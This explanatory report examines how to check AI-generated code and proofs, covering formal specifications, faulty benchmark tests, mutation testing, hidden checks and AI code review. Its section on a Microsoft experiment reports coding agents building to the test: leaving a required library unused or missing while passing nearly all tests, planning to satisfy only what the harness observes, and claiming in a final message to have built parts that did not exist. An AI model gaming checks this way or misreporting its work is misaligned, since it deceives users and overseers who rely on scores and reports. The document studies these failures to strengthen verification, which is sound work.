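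By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had Lean proofs for all 1,007 VeriContest problems. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, proved all 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest, even at its lowest effort setting.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model and could revise each proof after seeing Lean's error messages. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave it the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs, it solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Feedback from the checker therefore seems to explain much of the improvement. The model may also have seen the published Verus proofs in training. Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, the company that makes Rust-Prover.

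The specifications in this experiment already existed, so the researchers only had to translate them into their own format. They confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations by running them on the benchmark's correct and deliberately altered answers. An AI agent reviewed many of the others and found no errors, but it sampled only 40 of the 178 specifications in two groups, leaving 138 with neither a full test nor a review.

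Larger programs are harder to prove correct. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, gave agents 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. There were ten projects that no agent completed. To prove the hardest specifications, an agent first had to discover and prove properties of the whole project. Newer models would probably do better, especially with more than the 90 minutes each agent had.

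Results are also weaker when the AI system writes the specification itself. Vempaty and colleagues' own system writes the specification, then the program and the proof. Of the Rust programs it fully verified, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% failed them on the LeetCode problems in VeriContest. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests. But among the 1,316 verified LeetCode programs that passed, only 535 (41%) had a specification that passed the checks for matching the task. In the other cases, the program was apparently right, but the proof established too little to show that it did the task.

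### Errors in specifications

People get specifications wrong too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. They found apparent errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

In 15 problems, the specification used "and" where it should have used "if … then". In the sorting example, the ordering condition reads "if *i* and *j* are positions in the list with *i* before *j*, then the numbers are in order". With "and" instead, it would require every pair of whole numbers, including −1 and −2, to be positions in the list, which no program could satisfy.

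An impossible specification is exposed when every proof attempt fails, but one that is too weak makes the proof easier and can go unnoticed. Sosso and colleagues found that each agent proved programs correct against 24 to 34 of the flawed specifications, and that attempting the proofs exposed only about half of the flaws.

Comparing specifications exposed more flaws. An agent wrote its own specification from the English description and tried to prove it equivalent to the official one. If the two differed, at least one was wrong or the description was ambiguous. In 13 further problems, both versions were defensible, and only the person who wanted the program could have chosen between them.

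Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs revealed errors that human reviewers had missed. Such a proof can't show that a satisfiable specification describes the wrong thing, so the researchers still had people read every specification.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

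In mathematics, the specification is the statement of the theorem, which is often much shorter than its proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 formalised results. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

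One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problem. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign, so the faulty argument presumably had no complete Lean proof.

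Outside reviewers have checked only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, considered seven relevant, and found only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which are the majority. At the end of November, Infobae reported corrections to further manuscripts whose errors had invalidated their conclusions.

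When a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians can skip checking the argument, but they must confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the theorem in the manuscript. They also have to judge whether the result is new, because Lean's kernel can't detect ideas taken from other papers without proper citation. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with a Lean proof of every result, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

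### Which outputs are worth proving?

A $1.20 proof can cost less than paying someone to read a short function. But someone still has to read the specification, so a proof saves effort only when the specification is shorter than the program or changes less often.

The sorting specification has two lines, while a fast sorting program may have dozens. An agent can also rewrite the program many times and prove each version against the same two lines. But in one VeriContest problem, where the function returns the digits of a number in reverse, Serbanuta and colleagues' specification is longer than the function, so a team that needs this function once might as well read the code.

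A proof can greatly reduce how much people need to read to check a big system. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how Claude Code agents helped to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel, using 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Most of those lines are proofs that nobody needs to read, provided that Rocq accepts them and they establish the main theorem. The agents also write specifications for individual functions. If the specifications for different parts of the system conflict, the proof of the main theorem fails, so people can concentrate on that theorem and the definitions it uses.

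Some specifications cover only part of what people want. A natural specification for a file compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies this. The specification can't also require every file to become smaller, because no program can do that without losing information. A team could prove that no data is lost and measure how much space the program saves on typical files.

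Specifications also often omit speed. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct. The new code still met every specification.

For many outputs, nobody can write the important conditions formally. For example, no formula can determine whether a summary of a patient's history includes what the next doctor needs. A proof can still cover a critical part of the software, such as by showing that only the patient's own doctors can open the record.

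Reading a specification also takes training. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study could judge a web page by trying it, but she would probably have struggled with a page of Lean. An AI model could explain the conditions to her in plain English, but somebody would have to check the explanation. It would be safer to show her examples of outputs that the specification accepts and rejects, because a program can often work these out from the specification itself.

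## Can output pass every check and still be wrong?

Yes, because the checks may not cover every requirement. Ye and colleagues' agents proved slow programs correct because no specification covered speed. An agent can even leave out the main thing the user asked for and still get a near-perfect test score, as happened repeatedly in an experiment at Microsoft described in *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026).

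### High scores with unused libraries

The agents had to rebuild a data table in which users can sort and resize columns and select rows. The original is one of a set of components that Microsoft uses in products such as Office 365 and Teams. It works with React, a framework for building web pages, and the agents had to write a version for Angular, a different framework. The instructions asked for a library of reusable parts that other programmers could put into their own pages, and ruled out a one-off demonstration. The original code served as the specification, so the agents could look up how every feature should behave.

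Ma and colleagues ran GitHub's Copilot agent nine times with each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. For each model, the agent had no access to the researchers' 222 tests in three runs. In three others, it could run the tests without limit, but the instructions told it to use them as an aid and not as the goal. In the last three, it had the same access without that warning. When the agent ran the tests, it saw each test's name and whether the test passed, but it couldn't read the test's code.

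A library does nothing visible until a page uses it, so the tests operated a demonstration page in a browser. They could detect that a column had become wider, but not whether the library or the page's own code had widened it.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189; no runs affected | 148, 166, 173; no runs affected |
| Tests and a warning | 222, 222, 222; no runs affected | 221, 222, 161; two runs affected |
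| Tests, no warning | 222, 222, 222; two runs affected | 222, 221, 221; all three runs affected |

*Each cell gives the number of tests passed in each run, out of 222. In an affected run, the page bypassed part of the library or the library lacked that part.*

Eleven of the twelve runs with tests scored 221 or 222. The other scored 161, and in that run GPT-5.5 never used the tests. But in seven of the twelve runs, at least one of the library's four main parts was unused or missing. These parts track the selected rows, the sort order, the column widths and the user's position during keyboard navigation. Of the 48 parts across the twelve runs, 12 existed but the page never used them, and eight were missing. In all 20 cases, the page contained its own version of the feature.

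One GPT-5.5 run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, but the agent's final message listed reusable parts of the table, sorting, selection and resizing among the things it had built. In another run, the agent planned early on to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". A programmer who relied on the test score and tried to use one of these libraries would find that a feature was missing or that nobody had tested it.

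In the runs without tests, the agents wrote usable libraries, but these lacked between 33 and 74 of the 222 tested behaviours. The agents had checked their work with unit tests, which test pieces of code separately, and these didn't cover what happens when somebody clicks and drags in a browser. Only one agent considered a fuller test in a browser, and it decided that its unit tests were enough.

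### How switching off the library proved it

Ma and colleagues first counted the places where each page called the library. They then confirmed the result with an experiment called a no-op ablation. A no-op is an instruction that does nothing, and an ablation removes one part of a system to see what depends on it. It works as follows:

1. Choose the function in the library that does the work, such as the one that changes a column's width.
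2. Replace its contents with a no-op. Its name and inputs stay the same, so the program still compiles.
3. Run the tests for that feature again.

In one of Claude's runs, passing resizing tests fell from 29 to 17, so the page depended on the library. In a GPT-5.5 run that had also scored 222, all 29 still passed. Its page had a separate copy of the resizing code, so the library's version could have been broken without affecting the score.

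The researchers switched off each of the 12 unused parts, and the test results never changed. When they switched off three parts that the pages did use, the number of passing tests fell by 12, 15 and 7. Without these three controls, the unchanged results could have meant that the edit had failed to disable anything.

### What 18 runs can show

The ablation shows that output can score nearly perfectly while leaving the library unused. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the experiment covered only one task and two models, with three runs for each combination. In runs with tests, GPT-5.5 bypassed the library five times out of six and Claude two times out of six. If both models were equally likely to bypass it, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about 12% of the time.

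The evidence that access to the tests caused the problem is somewhat stronger. If the tests made no difference, there would be only about a 2.5% chance that all seven affected runs would be among the twelve with tests. But agents with tests also received the original's demonstration pages, which may have encouraged them to work on a page instead of a library.

The researchers also had to write demonstration pages designed to use the six libraries built without tests. An early version of one page supplied behaviour that the library lacked, and correcting it lowered the score from 170 to 148. One library had no component for arrow-key navigation, but the audit recorded no problem there. The difference between the groups may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

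Ma and colleagues call this failure "building to the test" and attribute it to agents treating an available test suite as the definition of finished work. The warning may have helped Claude, which used its library in all three runs with the warning and in only one of the three without it. With so few runs, the difference could be chance.

### When nobody can see the failure

A programmer could have found the unused libraries by reading the code. The operator of the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied couldn't do this, and several of the checks she relied on instead had failed unnoticed.

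Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records. Before she approved each change for release, a separate AI agent reviewed the code and she tried the change in a private copy of the platform. The clearest failures involved things she couldn't try out this way.

Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions from these failures. The table adds a possible way to answer each one.

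| What went wrong | Question about the check | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors confirmed steps in the backup process, not a usable backup | Does it observe the intended result? | Give it a backup that nobody can restore |
| An audit stopped without reporting a failure | Is there evidence that it ran? | Stop it on purpose and wait for an alarm |
| A pass rate counted only the checks that returned a result | Do missing results stay visible? | Remove one result and see whether the report changes |
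| A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and kept repairing it | What can a wrong verdict set off? | Start a long job in a test copy and count the repairs |

Her checks covered 69 of 84 items from outside security lists, but that doesn't show that the checks worked. The lists are also public, and the AI models that helped build the checks may have learned from those lists, so the overlap is weaker evidence than if the checks had been developed independently.

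The study shows how checks can fail, but not whether the operator's process reduced the number of defects. It had no comparison platform, and the operator had helped create the process she described.

### Tests written by experts

Better test writers don't fully solve the problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used to compare coding agents. Each problem comes from a bug report in a public project, and its tests come from the change that fixed the bug. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had three software experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed those with bad tests or unclear descriptions.

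OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16% of the full set.

Most of the faults made the tests reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details the user had no reason to care about. One problem was to make a program show type information in its diagrams. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and covered features that weren't in the description. One description included only one fault in a mathematical function, but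 the tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

After this audit, OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the full set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 as broken (34.1% of the full set). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

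The Pro audit also found tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the review by AI agents. The gap suggests that lenient tests are harder to recognise than overly strict ones, because a wrongly accepted solution leaves no failure to investigate.

The first audit selected problems that a model often failed, so it was particularly unlikely to find lenient tests, and its 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362 problems. Neither audit gives a reliable escape rate. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, since faulty tests can lower its models' scores. But a separate audit reached a similar conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a review of the whole set that judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

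These tests failed partly because programmers wrote them for a different purpose. A programmer who fixes a fault usually tests that particular fix and has no reason to allow for every other correct solution. A company that uses tests from its old pull requests to check agents' new work may have the same problem.

### Writing tests without seeing the code

Tests that someone writes after reading the code can also repeat the code's mistakes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* by asking 11 AI models to write tests for 470 small programming tasks. The models saw a description of the task, a correct or faulty program, or both. The researchers then ran the tests on a correct program to see whether the expected answers were right, and on a faulty program written by an AI model to see whether the tests caught it.

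| What the model saw | Tests with the right answer | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72% | 41% |
| Description and correct code | 74% | 47% |
| Description and faulty code | 47% | 38% |
| Faulty code only | 47% | 23% |

*Averages across three sets of tasks. Only tests with the right answer count towards the last column.*

Faulty code greatly increased the number of wrong tests. A wrong test can do lasting harm because it may pass while the code is faulty and then fail when somebody fixes the code.

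When models wrote tests from faulty code alone, the tests caught 23% of the faulty programs. Adding a description of what the program should do raised the share to 38%, and then removing the code raised it only to 41%. For catching defects, knowing what the program should do seems to matter more than not having seen the code.

Correct code can also help the test author find cases worth testing, and hiding the code removes that help. By these averages, showing the code makes the tests more accurate only if the code is correct more than about 94% of the time, but it increases the share of defects caught if the code is correct more than about 27% of the time. A team could get some of both benefits by having an agent write tests from the description first, then add more after reading the code. If the new tests contradict the old ones, someone should check the description before changing either.

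Huang and colleagues also tried 993 faults from real projects. Given the code without a description, the models produced usable tests for only 41 of them. On those 41, tests based on correct code caught 13.5% of the faults and tests based on faulty code caught 7.1%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones would probably do better, and the gap may have changed. More encouragingly for agents that test their own work, the models were less likely to be misled by faulty code they had written themselves than by other faulty code.

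The experiment also shows the limits of test coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. With a description and correct code, the tests ran 97% of the lines but caught only 47% of the faulty programs. A line can run and produce a wrong result that no test checks.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Fault seeding measures what coverage doesn't. For code, a program can plant the defects automatically, making one small change at a time and running the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. This is mutation testing. The mutation score is

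mutants that the tests catch / (all mutants − mutants that behave like the original).

One version of the earlier bill-splitting function hands out the leftover cents one at a time, starting with the first person. The table shows five mutants of this version and three ways of testing them.

| Change to the function | 900 cents, three people: expect 300 each | 1,000 cents, three people: expect 334, 333, 333 | Many random bills: shares add up and differ by at most one cent |
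|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two cents at a time instead of one | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Subtracts a cent instead of adding one | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Hands out one cent too few | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Returns one share too many | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Starts with the second person | Missed | Caught | Missed |

The 900-cent example has a mutation score of 1/5, or 20%, because a bill that divides evenly never uses the code for leftover cents. The 1,000-cent example scores 100%, and the random bills score 80%.

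But the example with the highest score isn't necessarily the best test. If users don't mind who pays the extra cent, the last mutant is a correct function, and the 1,000-cent example that rejects it is too narrow, like the test that required the name "get_annotation". The formula excludes mutants that behave exactly like the original because no test should catch them. It makes sense to also exclude mutants that users would accept, and then the 1,000-cent example and the random bills both score 4/4. A team therefore learns more from looking at each missed mutant than from trying to raise the score.

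Fault seeding doesn't have to be automatic or involve changes to code. The healthcare operator recreated past failures to see whether the corresponding tests failed. She told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Ma and colleagues' ablation works the same way. Disabling part of a library plants a serious fault, and the 222 tests did not detect it in any of the 12 unused parts.

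*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses planted faults to decide whether a set of tests is ready. In the benchmark, agents build whole programs from a written description. Before releasing a task, the researchers confirm that a working program passes its tests and that versions with planted defects or forbidden shortcuts fail. Including shortcuts is useful because an agent's output can fail in ways that an ordinary programming mistake would not. For Microsoft's data table, a team could have planted a demonstration page that ignored the library. That page would have passed, and the team would have known before the first run that the tests were missing something.

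If a suite catches all of 60 planted faults, a team can be 95% confident that the suite misses fewer than about 5% of faults of that kind. The result may not apply to other kinds. Huang and colleagues tested with real mistakes made by AI models because mutants can differ greatly from real bugs. Mutation testing also changes only code that exists, so it can't directly represent a missing feature. For example, no small change to the bill function would represent the flatmates' wish to pay according to their electricity use. A team can make planted faults more realistic by reusing defects that got past its earlier checks and by deleting whole features.

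### Hiding checks from the agent

If an agent can't see a check, it can't write its output to suit that check. How well hiding checks works depends on what the team hides. Ma and colleagues hid the code of their tests but let agents see the results and run the tests repeatedly. Claude ran them 35 to 114 times per run. The agents could tell what to build next from the names of the failing tests alone.

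Yang and colleagues keep their tests hidden until the agent declares its work finished. They then copy the program to a clean machine with no network connection, run the tests there, and return nothing to the agent. In 306 attempts by 18 combinations of models and agent software, 255 programs received a full evaluation on the hidden tests, and 121 of those (47%) failed at least one test. Most of these were nearly right, with 95 passing at least 90% of the tests. A team that relied on the agents' own judgement would have accepted all 121.

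This share includes weak models. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex software, failed two of 17 tasks, and the worst failed 16. Some of the hidden tests may also be too narrow. Yang and colleagues confirmed that a working program passes each suite, but this doesn't rule out narrow tests, because the original fixes passed SWE-bench's faulty tests too. They reduced the risk further by rewriting the projects' own tests to use only functions named in the agent's instructions.

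Hidden tests lose their value if the answers are available elsewhere. The tests in SWE-bench Verified are hidden from the agent, but the problems and their solutions are public and have entered the training data of AI models. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, but the model had learned of it from the project's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A company that tests agents on its own past work should first remove the later versions of the code.

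Hiding the tests also deprives the agent of useful feedback. In Microsoft's experiment, agents that weren't given the tests passed an average of 170 of the 222 tests, while most agents that were given them passed all or nearly all. A team can keep one set of tests for the agent to use while it works and a separate set for the final decision. If a hidden test fails, somebody has to tell the agent what to fix, which reveals the test. The team can then move that test to the visible set and write a new hidden one.

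Even a completely hidden check has to test for the right thing. Ma and colleagues' tests examined only the page, so output that left the library unused would have passed even if the tests had been secret until the end.

### StrongDM's held-out scenarios

StrongDM, whose software controls access to companies' computer systems, uses hidden checks in place of human code review. Three of its engineers published the method in February 2026, and Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes it. Agents write, test and release the software, while people write the specifications, choose the test scenarios and watch the scores without reading the code.

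A scenario describes a user's task from beginning to end. StrongDM often stores its scenarios outside the codebase because an agent can rewrite a test to match faulty code, or write code that passes a test without doing anything useful. The company compares the scenarios to a holdout set, which is data that researchers keep out of a model's training so they can test it on examples it hasn't seen. Simon Willison, a programmer who saw a demonstration, likens the method to hiring an outside team to test software, which is expensive but effective.

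The software may behave differently from run to run because much of it contains AI agents itself. StrongDM therefore replaced the single verdict "all tests pass" with a measure called satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs of all scenarios.

An AI model judges each run, so the measure also depends on how reliable that model is.

StrongDM built imitations of outside services that its software works with, including the login service Okta and the messaging service Slack. According to the company's *Digital Twin Universe*, these imitations let it run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures too dangerous to cause in a live service.

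The method addresses two weaknesses of ordinary tests. Agents can't edit scenarios they can't access, and a scenario that covers a whole task is less likely to depend on details such as a function's name. But an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and 980 of the 1,000 runs are satisfactory. The 20 failures could be isolated slips in different scenarios, or they could all come from one scenario that fails every time, such as removing a former employee's access. Satisfaction is 98% in both cases. A security company would need a separate failure limit for each scenario, and would probably allow no failures in some of them.

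The software can also pass every scenario and still let the wrong person in if the copy of Okta reports a closed account differently from the real service. A team can look for such differences by sending the same harmless requests to a copy and the real service and comparing the answers.

It is also unclear how long the scenarios stay independent. StrongDM says that agents test their code against realistic behaviour and revise it until it succeeds. If the results of the held-out scenarios guide those revisions, the agents may start writing code to pass those scenarios, even without seeing their text. Microsoft's agents did this when they could see little more than the tests' names and results.

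### Adding a different kind of measure

Checks of the same kind often miss the same errors. Thousands more browser tests on Microsoft's demonstration pages would still have missed the unused libraries. Counting how often each page called its library revealed them, because the count doesn't depend on how the page behaves.

Suppose an agent copies invoices into a database, and a program checks that the lines of each invoice add up to its total. If the agent skips an invoice, every record still passes. Comparing the number of invoices received with the number of records would reveal the gap, although it wouldn't catch a wrong amount. A second check is useful if it could fail when the first passes, and a good way to choose one is to ask for an example of such a case.

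Indirect signs of quality are easier to measure but less reliable. Without the researchers' tests, Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests in each run and included the file needed to publish an Angular library. With the researchers' tests, it did neither in any of the six runs. A team tracking these signs would have noticed a change in how the agent worked. But the page bypassed part of the library in only two of those six runs, so four of the six warnings would have been false alarms about that problem.

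An agent that knows about the second measure may also optimize for it. For example, if the measure counts calls to the library, the agent could write a page that calls the library and ignores the result. The no-op ablation would still catch this, because switching off the library would not change the page. Ablation takes longer than counting because the tests must run again for each part, so a team might use it only before a release or on a sample of outputs.

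### An alarm when a check doesn't run

If a team is notified only of failures, a check that has stopped running looks the same as one that always passes. The solution is to have each check report every time it runs, even when it finds nothing wrong, and to have a separate program raise an alarm when an expected report is missing. For an audit that should finish by two o'clock every night, the alarm might go off at three if no report has arrived.

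The report should also include how much the check examined. Yang and colleagues accept a pass only with evidence that at least one test ran, which rules out an empty test run. A fixed test suite allows a stricter rule, that every expected result must arrive. If 222 results are expected and only 200 arrive, the run is incomplete, even if all 200 are passes. For this reason, Ma and colleagues confirmed that every scoring run was complete. An audit of records needs a similar count, because it will find no errors if it reads from an empty folder.

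The program that detects missing reports can also fail. Running it on a different machine from the checks prevents a single breakdown from stopping both. A team can also occasionally disable a check to see whether anyone receives a warning.

The alarm should have limited power to act by itself. On the healthcare platform, the false alarm did most of its harm by repeatedly starting repairs. Allowing one automatic attempt and then alerting a person would have stopped the repetition, but a real failure at night may then last until somebody responds. The limit is therefore most useful for repairs that can interrupt legitimate work, and less necessary for harmless actions such as making another copy of a backup.

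## Can one AI system review another's work?

An AI reviewer can read output as fast as an agent writes it, and it can comment on things no test covers. How many defects it finds depends heavily on the material and on how many false alarms the team accepts. Different models often miss the same defects, which limits the benefit of adding more AI reviewers.

AI review is already common. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites GitHub's count of more than 60 million reviews by Copilot. When an AI agent writes code, the same product often reviews it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) lists 166,442 pull requests that Copilot both wrote and reviewed, and 21,022 that other AI products wrote and Copilot reviewed. The author and reviewer may still be different models, since Copilot can run models from several companies.

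### Five ways to arrange a review

The simplest arrangement is to have a model check its own work in the same conversation. It already has the request and the reasons for its choices, but those reasons may lead it to defend a mistake. A fresh session that contains only the output removes this influence. Using a different model is also meant to avoid gaps that come from the first model's training.

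*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these arrangements on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same model, second pass in that conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Same model, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
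| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |

The fresh session found no more errors than the original conversation, but a larger share of its findings were correct. On a measure combining the two columns, only the second pass differed significantly from the fresh session, and it was worse. A different model could do better or worse than the original, so a reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence.

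These figures are rough. A program matched findings to errors by location and keywords, and counted a real error as a false alarm if nobody had planted it. Song also couldn't check the records of the same-model reviews against the model's original output.

In a fourth arrangement, each of several reviewers checks one aspect of the work, such as security or speed, and a coordinator merges their findings. The reviewers should work separately, because in an earlier pilot that Song describes, later reviewers could see the conclusions of previous ones and just confirmed them.

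Finally, a model can help a human reviewer, who is meant to filter out false alarms and add what the model missed. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, people kept most of the AI's comments and added little. In a randomised trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025), reviews took over 5% longer when an AI model suggested code changes in response to review comments.

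### How many defects do AI reviewers find?

An early study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), had encouraging results with models trained at OpenAI to criticise AI-written code. People preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

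Later studies have counted how many known defects a reviewer finds. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 bugs from the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified to the pull requests that had introduced them, then gave those pull requests to nine review systems. The best system found about a third of the bugs. With GPT-5.2, the better of two review methods found 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones.

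Newer models would probably find more bugs. But the bugs and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers had also removed bugs that an AI model judged impossible to recognise from the code.

A team shouldn't judge a reviewer by its comments alone, because reading them shows whether they make sense but not what the reviewer missed. In the same study, AI judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

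Pereira and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewers object to correct code. Dong (2026) did, in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, using programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. For general code, a program was defective if it passed the tests Haiku could see but failed hidden ones. The reviewers read each program several times, and in most rows of the table a program counts as flagged if any reading found a problem serious enough to block it.

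| Material and reviewer | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General code, GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General code, GPT-6 Astra, four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| General code, Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| As above, counting any finding, however minor | 59.1% | 34.0% |
| Scientific code, GPT-5.6 Terra told the whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
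| As above, told only to judge one step | 72.8% | 36.0% |

The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same readings, but counting minor findings turned it from one of the most lenient reviewers into one of the strictest. In the scientific code, the reviewer had objected to correct programs partly because they solved only one step of the problem, and clearer instructions removed many of those false alarms. A claim that a reviewer catches 60% of defects therefore means little unless it also gives the reviewer's false-alarm rate and instructions.

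Dong built the review system, and AI models made every judgement that needed a rater. But programs counted as defective only if they failed the hidden tests, so the table doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Other researchers have found faults in the scientific benchmark's tests, so some of the scientific programs that failed may be correct.

### When review makes the code worse

Some AI reviewers also rewrite the output, which can break it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read each program without running it and returned either the original or a revised version.

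| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it repaired 26 of the 33 wrong ones and broke five of the 83 correct ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, it repaired three of the ten wrong ones and broke 13 of the 106 correct ones. So few of Claude's programs were wrong that even a modest rate of needless changes outweighed the benefit of the repairs.

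The study recommends having Claude review GPT-5.5's work. But Claude alone scored slightly higher than that pair and cost about half as much, at $0.23 per task against $0.44. For these problems, a team with access to both models would have done better to have Claude write the programs. It could also have kept the original and revised versions of each program and tested both before accepting the reviewer's changes.

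### Which comments do developers act on?

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. But the agents made over three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each group. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did.

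The share of AI review comments that developers accept or resolve varies widely across companies. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate that developers resolved nearly 40% of the comments from AutoCommenter, Google's tool for checking written best practices. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports that in a week-long trial, developers on one production line accepted 84% of an AI security reviewer's comments on C and C++ code and 71% on Java, while acceptance on a second line remained low.

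A high rate of resolved review comments doesn't show that the defects are gone. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) cites a finding that 73.8% of automated comments were resolved at the company Beko, and explains why "resolved" can mean little. Suppose a reviewer points out that an order form accepts a quantity of −3, when only positive numbers make sense. The programmer blocks negative numbers and closes the comment, but the form still accepts zero. Even a complete repair can fail later if someone changes a function it depends on.

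Alenezi used artificial project histories to test a rule that treats a review comment as resolved once its line has changed. When the problem was still there, the rule reported it as resolved 72.9% of the time. The artificial histories can't show how often this happens in real projects. A team can avoid this error by attaching a test to each comment where possible and rerunning it after relevant changes.

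### How well do AI judges agree with experts?

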